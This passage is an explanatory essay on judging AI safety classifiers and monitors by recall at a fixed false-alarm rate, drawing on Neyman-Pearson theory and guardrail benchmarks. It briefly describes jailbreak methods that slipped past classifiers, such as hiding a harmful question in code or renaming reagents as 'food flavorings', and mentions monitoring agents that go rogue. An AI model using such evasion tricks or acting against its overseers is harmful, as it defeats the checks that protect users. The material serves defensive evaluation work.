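# Judging AI safety classifiers under a fixed false alarm budget

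## Safety classifiers, their two kinds of error, and the threshold between them

A safety classifier is a model that reads an AI system's traffic, scores each item for harm, and raises an alarm when the score passes a set threshold. Developers train large language models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding prompts that get around this training (jailbreaks), so the larger companies run classifiers as a further defence. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes small AI systems that check whether a user is asking Claude Fable 5, a highly capable model, for restricted help with biology, and whether the model is producing it.

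A classifier is called a guardrail if its alarm blocks or reroutes something, and a monitor if its alarm prompts a review. Many classifiers are language models fine-tuned for this task. Others are probes, which are small classifiers that take as input a language model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing each word) instead of its text. The model computes these numbers anyway, so running a probe takes very little extra computation.

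### Where classifiers sit and what an alarm does

A classifier can read the request before the model answers it, or the answer as the model writes it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that attackers could get past two separate classifiers, one at each point. Some attackers scattered a harmful question through a block of computer code. Others had the model call chemical reagents "food flavorings", so that the answer looked innocent to a classifier that had not read the question. The remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. In tests with human attackers, it had less than half as many serious vulnerabilities per attempt as the two separate classifiers.

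Agents, which are language models that use tools to run commands, edit files or send data, need a classifier in a third position. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that judges an agent's proposed commands before they run. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's own prose, so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve a command. OpenAI also monitors agents for misaligned behaviour. According to its *Safety overview* (2026) for the model GPT-6 Astra, this monitoring covers all tool-using work in the model's external deployment.

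Systems respond to alarms in different ways. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that an attempt to extract the model's hidden reasoning is blocked outright, while a request for help with a subject such as toxicology moves the conversation from Opus 5.5 to the less capable Opus 5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a classifier that reads activations and can pause an answer halfway while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful. If it is not, the answer resumes. When Anthropic's classifier blocks an agent's command, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system escalates to a human.

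OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the strongest response to an alarm in these documents. It concerns models still in training or testing. An alarm about a critical security boundary pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

The number of false alarms an operator can tolerate therefore depends on whether each one causes a moment's delay or halts a training run. This is why many systems use a cascade, in which a classifier that uses little compute screens everything and a better one examines only what the first has flagged. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a cascade with a probe as the first stage. In an earlier version that Cunningham and colleagues tested, the first stage passed about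 10% of traffic to the second. That rate would be too high if every flagged request were refused, but it is workable when a flag only triggers a second check.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

A classifier's raw output is a numerical score. To get a score from a language model that answers in words, *TWGuard* (2026), a case study of guardrails for a local linguistic context, uses the probability that the model assigns to the first token (a word or piece of a word) of its output. A simple probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. The score need not be a true probability. Tong, Feng and Li (2016) point out in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* that a higher score only has to mean a higher chance of belonging to the class in question.

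The classifier raises an alarm when an item's score is above the threshold. One way to choose the threshold is to score a calibration set of harmless items held out from training, then place it so that only the tolerated share of those items scores higher. Cunningham and colleagues did something close to this when they chose thresholds so that their system would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

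A classifier with a threshold can make two kinds of error. It can flag a harmless item or miss a harmful one.

- The false alarm rate is the share of harmless items that the classifier flags. Other names for it are the false positive rate and the type I error.
- Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags. Medicine calls it sensitivity. One minus recall is the miss rate, or type II error.

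A classifier's recall and false alarm rate at a given threshold make up an operating point. Recall at 1% means recall at the threshold that flags 1% of harmless items. A false alarm budget, written α, is the highest false alarm rate an operator will accept.

Neither recall nor the false alarm rate means much alone. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session where one permission prompt showed a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands, a recall of 13.6%, and the classifier stopped 937, a recall of 89%. A classifier that blocked every command would have reached 100% recall but been unusable.

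Raising a classifier's threshold lowers both its false alarm rate and its recall. Adding a stricter second stage has a similar effect, which Anthropic measured in its agent classifier. The fast first stage flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. After a second stage reasoned about every flagged action, the false alarm rate fell to 0.4% and the miss rate rose to 17%. The miss rates come from only 52 real incidents, so the 17% could be off by about ten points in either direction. These four rates alone are not enough to judge whether the trade was good.

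False alarm rates also depend on what the operator counts as harmless. Anthropic defines a false positive as an alarm on content outside the restricted scope, and it places dual-use work such as virology inside that scope. If the classifier flags a vaccine researcher's legitimate virology question, the alarm therefore counts as correct. Two companies could report the same false alarm rate and treat that researcher quite differently.

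### One million requests

The false alarm rate covers only harmless items, and recall covers only harmful ones. Several of the most common measures combine the two classes, so they depend on the base rate, which is the share of all items that are harmful.

Accuracy is the share of all items that the classifier gets right. Precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision $P$ and recall $R$:

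$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

It is high only when both are high. Harmless items that the classifier correctly lets pass do not enter into F1 at all.

Suppose that a service receives 1,000,000 requests a day and that 100 of them are harmful, a base rate of 0.01%. The other 999,900 are harmless, so a false alarm rate of 1% produces 9,999 false alarms a day. Even if the classifier catches all 100 harmful requests, only 100 of the 10,099 alarms are correct, a precision of just under 1%. If the false alarm rate is 0.1% and the classifier still catches every harmful request, there are about 1,000 false alarms and precision is 9.1%.

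| Classifier | False alarms a day | Harmful requests caught | Accuracy | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never raises an alarm | 0 | 0 | 99.99% | undefined | 0 |
| 1% false alarm rate, perfect recall | 9,999 | 100 | 99.00% | 0.99% | 0.02 |
| 0.1% false alarm rate, perfect recall | about 1,000 | 100 | 99.90% | 9.1% | 0.17 |
| 0.1% false alarm rate, 50% recall | about 1,000 | 50 | 99.90% | 4.8% | 0.09 |

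The classifier that never raises an alarm has the best accuracy in the table. The last two rows have the same accuracy to two decimals, although one of these classifiers misses half of the harm. Tong and colleagues give the reason in a formula. The error rate, which is one minus accuracy, is a weighted sum of the two kinds of error, and the weights are the shares of the two classes:

$$\text{error rate} = P(\text{harmless}) \times \text{false alarm rate} + P(\text{harmful}) \times \text{miss rate}$$

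When one request in 10,000 is harmful, accuracy gives harmless requests a weight of 0.9999 and harmful ones a weight of 0.0001. Missing every harmful request then lowers accuracy about as much as flagging one harmless request in 10,000. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect in models that forecast whether an agent's coming actions will be risky. Their accuracy was fairly high despite poor recall of the risky cases, because correct forecasts on the harmless majority kept it high.

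A base rate of one in 10,000 is plausible for some kinds of harm. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns with the model would violate its harassment policy. For disallowed sexual content, the estimate was 70 in every 100,000. These figures describe the model's answers rather than users' requests, and they rest on automatic labels, so they give only the order of magnitude.

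Test sets usually contain far more harm than that, and precision does not carry over from one base rate to another. With base rate $\pi$, recall $r$ and false alarm rate $f$,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

*StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for detecting agents that go rogue, applies this formula to a monitor with 95.4% recall and a 5.6% false alarm rate. In its test set, 8.1% of the items were rogue, a base rate the paper calls realistic, and about 60% of the monitor's alarms were correct. At the base rate in the example above, a monitor with the same error rates would have a precision of 0.17%, or one correct alarm in nearly 600.

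The flag rate is the share of all traffic that a classifier flags. When harm is this rare, the flag rate nearly equals the false alarm rate, at 1.01% against 1% in the second row of the table. An operator can therefore estimate the false alarm rate well from live traffic without labelling any of it. Recall is much harder to measure, because someone has to find the harmful requests that the classifier missed.

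### The ROC curve and the area under it

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the operating point for every threshold, with the false alarm rate on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical. It starts at the bottom left, where the threshold is so high that the classifier flags nothing, and ends at the top right, where it flags everything. The curve follows the diagonal if the classifier scores at random, and goes straight up the left edge and then along the top if the classifier is perfect.

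AUROC is the area under this curve. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect ones. It is also the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with a tie counting as half. For example, if two harmful items score 0.9 and 0.6, and four harmless ones score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, there are eight pairs of a harmful and a harmless item. The harmful item scores higher in every pair except 0.6 and 0.7, so AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875.

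The area under the curve equals the share of harmful-harmless pairs in the right order because both are the same average. When the threshold is set at one harmless item's score, recall is the share of harmful items that score higher. Averaging this recall over all harmless items gives both quantities. AUROC is therefore the average recall over all false alarm rates from 0 to 100%, weighted equally, so rates below 1% can contribute at most 0.01 to it.

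Very different classifiers can have the same AUROC, as *A novel method for interrogating receiver operating characteristic curves* illustrates for medical tests. In a made-up example, classifier A catches 60% of harmful items with no false alarms, and its curve then runs straight to the top right corner. Classifier B's curve rises in a straight line from the bottom left and reaches full recall at a false alarm rate of 40%. Both have an AUROC of 0.80. At a false alarm rate of 1%, A catches about 60% of harmful items and B catches 2.5%. If the operator could accept a false alarm rate of 40%, B would be the better choice, because it would catch every harmful item while A would miss about a quarter.

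Partial AUC is the area under only a chosen part of the curve, for instance the part below a false alarm rate of 1%.

### The question and the rival answers

Deployed safety classifiers often have to work at false alarm rates below 1%, according to *Reasoning's Razor* (2025). The study also found that letting models reason before giving a verdict raised their accuracy but lowered their recall at a 1% false alarm rate. A developer who picks classifiers by accuracy could therefore choose the wrong one. It is less clear which measure should replace accuracy, or whether developers should rely on a single measure, and the answer affects how they train and rank classifiers.

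One approach, Neyman-Pearson classification, sets a limit on the false alarm rate and then seeks the highest recall within it. Many benchmarks instead use overall scores such as accuracy, F1 or AUROC, which do not depend on any one operator's false alarm budget. *TRACE* (2026), a recent guardrail benchmark, reports both error rates but treats F1 as its reliable indicator of correct judgement. A third approach assigns a loss to each false alarm and each miss, then picks the classifier and threshold with the lowest expected loss. Others would limit the share of harmful cases that the classifier misses and accept whatever false alarms result. Tong and colleagues similarly limit misses in their example of cancer diagnosis, where a miss means telling a patient with cancer that they are healthy.

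## The case for fixing the false alarm rate first

A company that runs a safety classifier rarely knows how much harm passes through its service, but it can usually say how many alarms it can handle. The Neyman-Pearson view starts from that number, the false alarm budget α, and treats it as a limit:

$$\text{maximise recall} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{false alarm rate} \le \alpha$$

Scott and Nowak (2005), in *A Neyman–Pearson Approach to Statistical Learning*, give the example of a detector that monitors a computer network for intruders. Its operator can set α so that the detector flags as many events as the operator has the resources to inspect. In the service with a million requests a day, a team that can review 1,000 alarms a day has a false alarm budget of about 0.1%.

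The view is named after the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who solved this problem for scientific hypothesis testing. In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933), they looked for a "rule of behaviour" that would seldom go wrong over many cases, for instance by rejecting true hypotheses no more than once in a hundred times, because they doubted that probability alone could show whether a particular hypothesis was true. A safety classifier is such a rule. It tests the hypothesis that a request is harmless and raises an alarm when it rejects that hypothesis. Neyman and Pearson compared the two possible errors to convicting an innocent man and acquitting a guilty one. They wrote that mathematics can show how to control and minimise the risks of these errors, but that the investigator has to decide how to balance them.

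### Why the best rule uses a ratio

Their main result, now called the Neyman-Pearson lemma, gives the best possible rule for someone who knows how harmless and harmful items are distributed. Let $f_0(x)$ be how common an item $x$ is among harmless items, and $f_1(x)$ how common it is among harmful ones. The likelihood ratio is

$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}$$

The best rule flags $x$ when $\Lambda(x)$ is greater than a cut-off $k$, chosen so that $\Lambda$ exceeds $k$ for a share α of harmless items. A smaller budget α means a higher cut-off.

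An invented example shows why the ratio is the right quantity. Suppose that requests come in four kinds.

| Kind of request | Share of harmless requests | Share of harmful requests | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 20% | 100 |
| 2 | 0.8% | 24% | 30 |
| 3 | 1.0% | 26% | 26 |
| 4 | 98.0% | 30% | 0.3 |

With a budget of 1%, the operator could flag kind 3, which contains more of the harm than kind 1 or kind 2 alone and uses the whole budget. Recall is then 26%. Flagging kinds 1 and 2 together also flags 1% of harmless requests, but recall is 44%.

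No other rule with this budget has higher recall. Another rule would have to stop flagging some requests of kinds 1 and 2 and use the freed budget on kinds 3 and 4. For every 0.1 percentage points of false alarms it moves, it loses at least 3 points of recall and gains at most 2.6. Neyman and Pearson's proof generalizes this argument. If another rule has the same false alarm rate as the ratio rule, the items that only it flags contain the same share of the harmless class as the items that only the ratio rule flags. But the items that only the ratio rule flags all have ratios above $k$, and those that only the other rule flags have ratios of $k$ or less, so the ratio rule's recall is at least as high.

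*The Shadow Price of Power* (2009) explains the lemma in the language of economics. Flagging a few more items close to $x$ has a benefit, $f_1(x)$ of extra recall, and a cost, $f_0(x)$ of extra false alarms. The operator should keep adding items until the benefit falls to $k$ times the cost. The cut-off is therefore a price: it is the amount of recall that a slightly larger budget would buy, which is also the slope of the ROC curve at that operating point. (If the budget runs out partway through a kind, as it would at 0.5% in the table, the best rule flags a random part of that kind. Finely graded scores make this unnecessary.)

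The rule that makes the fewest errors overall uses the same ratio but a different cut-off. It flags an item when the item is more likely to be harmful than not. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that an item is harmful are its likelihood ratio times $\pi/(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the base rate, so this rule flags $x$ when

$$\Lambda(x) > \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

This rule's cut-off depends on the base rate but not on the false alarm budget. On a test set that is half harmful, the cut-off is 1, and the rule flags kinds 1, 2 and 3 with a false alarm rate of 2%, twice the budget. If one request in 50 is harmful, the cut-off rises to 49 and the rule flags only kind 1. If one in 10,000 is harmful, the cut-off is 9,999 and the rule flags nothing. With α at 1%, the Neyman-Pearson rule flags kinds 1 and 2 in all three cases. *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives both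 cut-offs for a linear classifier, with the class shares appearing only in the first rule's formula and α only in the Neyman-Pearson formula.

Fixing the false alarm rate matters when the share of harmful traffic changes. *Learning Your Way to Maximum Power* (2010) points out that a rule chosen to minimise errors, whether weighted or not, can then become arbitrarily bad. A Neyman-Pearson rule keeps the same false alarm rate and recall, as long as harmless items and harmful items each look the way they did before. New jailbreaks would break that condition for harmful items.

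The lemma also implies that the choice of measure would hardly matter if a classifier's scores put all items in the exact order of their likelihood ratios. Such a classifier would have the highest possible recall at every false alarm rate, and therefore the largest AUROC and, with a suitable threshold, the best accuracy. Learned classifiers only approximate this order. One may order the most suspicious items correctly and another the items in the middle of the range, so which one ranks higher depends on the measure.

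### From known distributions to learned classifiers

The lemma assumes that both distributions are known, but developers of safety classifiers have only labelled examples. According to Scott and Nowak, the theory of learning from examples under a false alarm constraint apparently began in 2002 with Cannon, Howse, Hush and Scovel. Their procedure starts with a collection of candidate classifiers and discards any whose false alarm rate on the harmless examples exceeds α by more than a small tolerance. It then picks the remaining classifier with the highest recall on the harmful examples. With enough data, the chosen classifier is very likely to have a false alarm rate close to α or below it, and a recall close to the best in the collection. *Learning Your Way to Maximum Power* calls this success surprising, because the procedure learns which items to flag without estimating either distribution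 or their ratio.

Scott and Nowak proved tighter guarantees, which need fewer examples, and let the procedure choose how complex a classifier to use. They also made a practical argument for the approach. The usual alternative is to weight each type of error, but someone must then say how much worse it is to miss a malignant tumour than to flag a benign one. The weights also have to be combined with base rates, which training data often misstate. Engineers may have to make machines fail on purpose to get examples of faults, and a cancer research institution sees far more cancer than the general population does. Safety test sets misstate base rates too. Scott and Nowak advised users to choose the method whose one free parameter, the false alarm limit α or the ratio of weights, they can set more realistically.

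According to *Neyman-Pearson Classification under High-Dimensional Settings* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2015), Rigollet and Tong objected in 2011 to the tolerance in these early procedures, arguing that a classifier should be held to the α its user chose. They wanted both a false alarm rate that stays within α with high probability and a miss rate that approaches the best possible as the data grow. Their method achieved this by imposing a limit stricter than α on the training examples and replacing the count of errors with a convex loss, which is easier to minimise. They also proved that procedures which minimise the plain count of errors cannot guarantee both.

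That negative result led Tong to estimate the two distributions directly and threshold their ratio, as the lemma prescribes. Zhao and colleagues extended this approach to data with thousands of features. The later algorithm by Tong and colleagues is more useful for guardrails because it works with any classifier that produces a score. A developer can keep an existing model and change only how they set its threshold, but they need enough held-out harmless examples to stay within the budget. Liu and colleagues have since applied the same algorithm to neural networks that screen molecules for toxicity.

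### Two classifiers that change places

How far can the usual measures lead an operator astray? Consider two new invented classifiers, A and B. Their scores for harmless items follow the same normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A's scores for harmful items have mean 2 and standard deviation 1, a set-up that Tong and colleagues also use in a simulation. B's scores for harmful items have mean 2.6 and standard deviation 2. Both raise an alarm when the score is above a threshold $t$. Writing $\Phi(z)$ for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$,

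$$\text{false alarm rate} = 1-\Phi(t), \qquad \text{recall}_A = 1-\Phi(t-2), \qquad \text{recall}_B = 1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{t-2.6}{2}\right)$$

Both classifiers have a false alarm rate of 1% at a threshold of 2.326. This threshold is 0.326 standard deviations above A's mean harmful score, so 37% of harmful items score above it. It is 0.137 standard deviations below B's mean harmful score, so 55% score above it.

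AUROC is the probability that a random harmful score is higher than a random harmless one. The difference between the two scores is normal, and its variance is the sum of their variances, so AUROC is $\Phi(2/\sqrt{2})$, or 0.921, for A and $\Phi(2.6/\sqrt{5})$, or 0.878, for B.

On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, A's accuracy is highest at a threshold of 1, where it gets 84.1% of each class right. B's is highest at a threshold of 1.34, where it gets 90.9% of harmless items and 73.6% of harmful ones right, or 82.3% overall.

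| Measure | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.921 | 0.878 | A |
| Best accuracy, balanced test | 0.841 | 0.823 | A |
| Recall at 10% | 76% | 75% | A |
| Recall at 5% | 64% | 68% | B |
| Recall at 1% | 37% | 55% | B |
| Recall at 0.1% | 14% | 40% | B |

If 100 of a million daily requests are harmful, A catches about 14 of them at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, while B catches about 40 with the same number of false alarms. A developer who chose by AUROC or accuracy would have deployed A.

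The reversal comes from the spread of the harmful scores. If both classifiers had the same spread, the one with the higher mean would have better recall at every threshold, and their ROC curves would never cross. B's wide spread puts many harmful items at very high scores and many others among the harmless ones. One point is a full standard deviation of A's harmful scores but only half a standard deviation of B's, so B's recall falls more slowly as the threshold rises. At low thresholds, the wide spread makes B miss more harmful items than A. With a threshold of 0, which flags half of all harmless items, A misses 2% of harmful items and B misses 10%. The curves cross where $t-2$ equals $(t-2.6)/2$, at $t=1.4$. The false alarm rate there is 8.1%, and both classifiers catch 73% of harmful items.

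B's advantage at false alarm rates below 8.1% adds only about 0.007 to its AUROC because that range is so narrow. A's advantage over the other 92% of the range adds about 0.051. Accuracy compares the classifiers at thresholds that suit a balanced test. At those thresholds, A flags 16% of harmless items and B flags 9%, so an operator with a 1% false alarm budget could use neither.

Under the lemma, the best rule for B differs slightly from a single threshold, because B's harmful scores are so spread out that an extremely low score is also evidence of harm. Neyman and Pearson worked through this case in 1933 and found that the best rule is to flag everything outside an interval, which for B is centred on −0.87. At a 1% budget, the lower end of the interval is near −4.1. So few items of either class score below it that flagging them would add less than 0.1 percentage points to recall.

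The example shows only that such reversals can happen. At a false alarm rate of 10%, which might suit the first stage of a cascade, A is slightly better than B. Fixing the false alarm rate makes the choice between them depend on the budget, which the operator knows.

### What this asks of a benchmark

A benchmark that follows this view sets every classifier to the same false alarm rate on the same harmless items, then compares recall on the same harmful items. *Reasoning's Razor* compares its models this way. Each classifier needs its own threshold, because a threshold of 0.5 may flag 2% of harmless requests with one model and 15% with another.

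Comparing classifiers at their default thresholds can mislead badly. Suppose classifier A ships with the threshold that maximised its balanced accuracy, while B's threshold is tuned for a 1% false alarm budget. A table of recalls would then show 84% for A and 55% for B, but A's recall is 37% when its false alarm rate is also 1%.

Every classifier has to be tested on the same harmless items because some are much easier to classify than others. A classifier that flags 1% of everyday small talk may flag a far larger share of harmless questions about medication or computer security. If each developer measured false alarms on its own data, the same 1% would represent different levels of strictness. The ratio of harmful to harmless items does not affect the false alarm rate or recall, so the benchmark can include as many harmful examples as it needs to measure recall well.

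Classifiers that only answer yes or no are harder to compare because they have no threshold to adjust. Unless the tester can recover a score from token probabilities, their false alarm rates will differ, and recall alone will not rank them fairly. *Performance measures for Neyman-Pearson classification* (2005) proposes measures that combine the false alarm and miss rates into one number.

### A precedent in privacy research

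Researchers in machine learning privacy have already debated much of this. In a membership inference attack, someone with access to a trained model tries to work out whether a particular example, such as one patient's record, was in its training data. Most papers had evaluated these attacks by accuracy or AUROC. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued for measuring recall at very low false alarm rates, such as 0.1% or even 0.001%.

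Carlini and colleagues compared two hypothetical privacy attacks with the same accuracy. One identifies 0.1% of users perfectly and guesses at random on everyone else, while the other is right 50.05% of the time on any user. The first is a serious breach of some people's privacy, but the second is practically useless. They then tested a real attack, which guesses that an example was in the training data if the model's error on it is low. Against an image classifier, the attack was 60% accurate on a balanced test, well above chance. Yet of the 1% of examples about which it was most confident, only 48% had been in the training data. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it identified no training examples.

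Their own attack, LiRA, applies the Neyman-Pearson lemma. The attacker trains many models, some with a given example and some without it, and records each model's error on that example. The attacker then fits a normal curve to each group's errors and takes the ratio of the two curves at the target model's error as the score, which shows which group that error fits better. At low false alarm rates, LiRA succeeded ten times as often as earlier attacks. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that, among attacks that use only a model's outputs, researchers still widely regard LiRA as the best at extremely low false alarm rates.

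The precedent is good evidence that average measures can hide failure at low false alarm rates. It is weaker evidence that relying on them leads to choosing the wrong method, since LiRA also beat the earlier attacks on accuracy and AUROC. But accuracy did misrank two of the earlier attacks, as one with 59.5% accuracy failed completely at low false alarm rates while another with 53.5% accuracy did better there.

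A miss is also more serious for a safety classifier than for an attack on training data. Carlini and colleagues note that a miss is benign for someone extracting training data, because the only result is that some data stay hidden. When a safety classifier misses, a harmful request gets through. So a guardrail that confidently catches 0.1% of harmful requests is close to worthless, even though an attack that confidently identifies 0.1% of members is a success. Safety researchers can use this work's method of comparison, but they can't treat such low recall as acceptable.

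### When the constraint leaves little recall

A classifier held to a strict budget can miss most of the harm. Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, stress that better training cannot always fix this. If harmless and harmful items look too much alike, no classifier can keep both error rates low, even one built with exact knowledge of both distributions. In their test on COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether defendants will reoffend, a Neyman-Pearson classifier kept one error rate below its 25% limit in most of 1,000 trials, but the other error rate was well above 25%.

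Zhao and colleagues found a starker case in gene data from patients with neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer. They allowed their classifier to miss at most 5% of high-risk patients. It missed 3.8%, but it wrongly classed 76% of low-risk patients as high-risk. Three standard methods made fewer errors on low-risk patients but missed 31% to 60% of high-risk ones.

Defenders of a fixed false alarm rate can reply that it reveals a classifier's weakness rather than creating it. In *Reasoning's Razor*, a safety classifier that reasons before answering caught 77% of harmful items at its default threshold, averaged over nine test sets, but it also flagged 15% of harmless items. With false alarms held to 1%, it caught 14% of harmful items. An operator who can tolerate only 1% could never have caught 77% with this classifier, and the lower figure shows that it is not ready for that job. Moving the threshold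 would not fix this, so the developer has to find a score that better separates harmful items from harmless ones, perhaps by giving the classifier more context to read.

Rava and Gang suggest instead letting the classifier leave uncertain items unlabelled. Their method uses two thresholds, labelling items that score above the higher or below the lower one and referring the rest for further assessment. A cascade treats uncertain requests in much the same way. With high probability, the method keeps both error rates within their limits, but only among the items it labels. If the two classes overlap heavily, most of the harmful requests may be among those referred.

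Answering that a classifier is not ready works well for a benchmark, which is meant to rank classifiers and expose weak ones. That answer helps less when an operator has to launch with the best classifier available and it catches 14% of harm at a 1% false alarm rate. The operator can accept the low recall, delay the launch, or raise the false alarm budget and annoy more users. The operator can't use the lemma to choose among these options, because it applies only once α is fixed.

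## The case for accuracy, F1 and the full ROC area

The publisher of a benchmark cannot choose one α that suits every reader, because readers have different false alarm budgets. Someone choosing a guardrail from a public leaderboard may not have worked out a budget at all. Accuracy, F1 and the full ROC area are more useful to these readers than critics of those measures suggest.

### What AUROC offers

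AUROC measures how well a classifier's scores separate harmful items from harmless ones. It doesn't require a threshold, so each operator can choose their own. The share of harmful items in the test set doesn't affect it.

The full ROC area also separates a classifier's ability to rank prompts from the threshold its developer chose. In IBM's *Granite Guardian* (2024), which compares the company's guardrails with others, Google's ShieldGemma-27B has an AUROC of 0.860 and an F1 of 0.437 on a set of 359 prompts. IBM's smallest model has a slightly lower AUROC, 0.844, but an F1 of 0.842. ShieldGemma ranks the prompts slightly better, but its F1 is only about half as high because its default threshold is too high for this test. A buyer who can change the threshold should therefore care about the ranking.

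AUROC also varies less from sample to sample than recall at a fixed false alarm rate, because every test item contributes to it. For example, a classifier like A in the previous section has an AUROC of 0.92 and a recall of 37% at a 1% false alarm rate. In 95 of 100 tests with 1,000 harmless and 200 harmful items, its measured AUROC would be within about 0.02 of the true value, but its measured recall could be off by as much as 11 percentage points. Only ten harmless items score above the 1% threshold, so a few unusual ones can move it a lot. Some guardrail tests are even smaller. XSTest, a set of prompts built to provoke false alarms, has 250 safe prompts, so two or three of them would set the threshold.

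A metric's low variance is not enough reason to prefer it, because the gaps between classifiers can also be larger at low false alarm rates. A and B differ by 0.04 in AUROC but by 18 points in recall at a 1% false alarm rate, and the classifier with the higher AUROC has the lower recall.

### Average precision

Average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve, is a compromise between AUROC and recall at a fixed false alarm rate. It is the mean of the precision at each level of recall as the threshold falls. Like AUROC, it doesn't require choosing a threshold, but it depends mainly on how well a classifier keeps harmless items out of its highest scores, and those are the scores an operator with a small false alarm budget flags. *TWGuard* used average precision to check that fine-tuning had improved a guardrail's scores rather than just moved its cut-off. It rose from 0.654 to 0.970.

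Unlike AUROC, average precision depends on the base rate. A classifier that scores at random has an average precision equal to the share of harmful items in the test. Two better classifiers might each catch half of the harmful items, one with a false alarm rate of 1% and the other with 5%. If half the test items are harmful, their precisions are 98% and 91%, so the second classifier's extra false alarms lower its precision only slightly. If one item in 1,000 is harmful, the precisions are 4.8% and 1.0%. An operator with a strict budget can therefore rely on average precision only if harm is about as rare in the test as in their traffic.

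Bassani and Sanchez (2024) decided against average precision for *GuardBench*, their benchmark of 40 datasets, because they found that it overemphasised precision at the expense of recall. It also requires a probability for each item, which makes it inconvenient for closed models.

### Verdicts as shipped

The best argument for F1 and accuracy is that they can be computed when a classifier gives a label but no score. Many guardrails output only "safe" or "unsafe", and some commercial interfaces don't expose the token probabilities needed to compute a score.

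Most users will also run a guardrail as its developer shipped it. They have no calibration set, and they can't tell from an AUROC of 0.92 how often the product will interrupt harmless conversations. F1 at the default setting measures how the product will perform as they use it. A large majority of harmless examples also can't inflate F1 the way it inflates accuracy.

Recent guardrail comparisons mostly follow this reasoning. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* ran each model as its developer documents, converted the answers to safe or unsafe, and averaged F1 over three datasets. Artificial Analysis made the comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, which develops several of the models tested, but says it did the analysis independently. *TRACE* also computes F1 from the verdicts that models return.

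IBM has used GuardBench to promote its guardrails. In *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*, IBM Research reports that Granite Guardian models held six of the top ten places and that the best scored 86%. IBM doesn't explain in the announcement what the percentage measures, but the leaderboard's scores are F1, so 86% is neither the share of harm caught nor the share of verdicts that were right.

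*The bitter lesson of misuse detection* presents BELLS, a benchmark from the AI safety centre CeSIA. BELLS bases 25% of its score on recall for plainly worded harmful prompts, 25% on recall for harmful prompts disguised as jailbreaks, and 50% on the false alarm rate for plain harmless prompts. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, ranked 14 guardrails by recall alone because they considered a miss worse than a false alarm. Hu, in *Safety-Flag*, ranked models by macro-F1, the average of F1 for the harmful class and F1 for the harmless class, but also published both error rates.

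| Benchmark | Headline measure | Threshold | Share of test items that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | F1, averaged over three datasets | Each model's own verdict | About 7% in ToxicChat, 44% in XSTest |
| *TRACE* | F1 | Each model's own verdict | 57% of prompts, 45% of final answers |
| GuardBench | F1, or recall where every item is harmful | Safe or unsafe label | 100% in 19 datasets, 7% to 69% in the other 21 |
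| BELLS | Weighted recall and false alarm rate | Each system's own verdict | Half of the plain prompts that count |
| Harsh and colleagues | Recall | Each model's own label | 55% |
| Safety-Flag | Macro-F1 | Each model's own verdict | About 50% |

None of these headline measures holds the false alarm rate fixed, but some other evaluations do report recall at a set rate. *Granite Guardian* computes recall at false alarm rates of 10%, 1% and 0.1%, but leaves the details to an appendix. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) reports both AUROC and recall at a false alarm rate of at most 10%. On one of its two tracks, Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard have similar AUROCs (0.913 and 0.897), but their recalls are 83% and 69%.

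### The same classifier on real traffic

We can test how well F1 on such a test set predicts F1 in use by comparing two classifiers as the share of harmful items falls. The first, PolyGuard-8B, has the highest F1 of the 18 guardrails that *TRACE* tested on prompts, at 0.91. It catches 90.4% of unsafe prompts and flags 9.1% of safe ones, and we assume that both rates stay the same as the share falls. The second is a stricter classifier from the million-request example, which catches 50% of harm but flags only 0.1% of harmless items.

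| Share of items that are harmful | F1, PolyGuard-8B's error rates | F1, stricter classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 1% | 0.17 | 0.63 |
| 0.01% | 0.002 | 0.09 |

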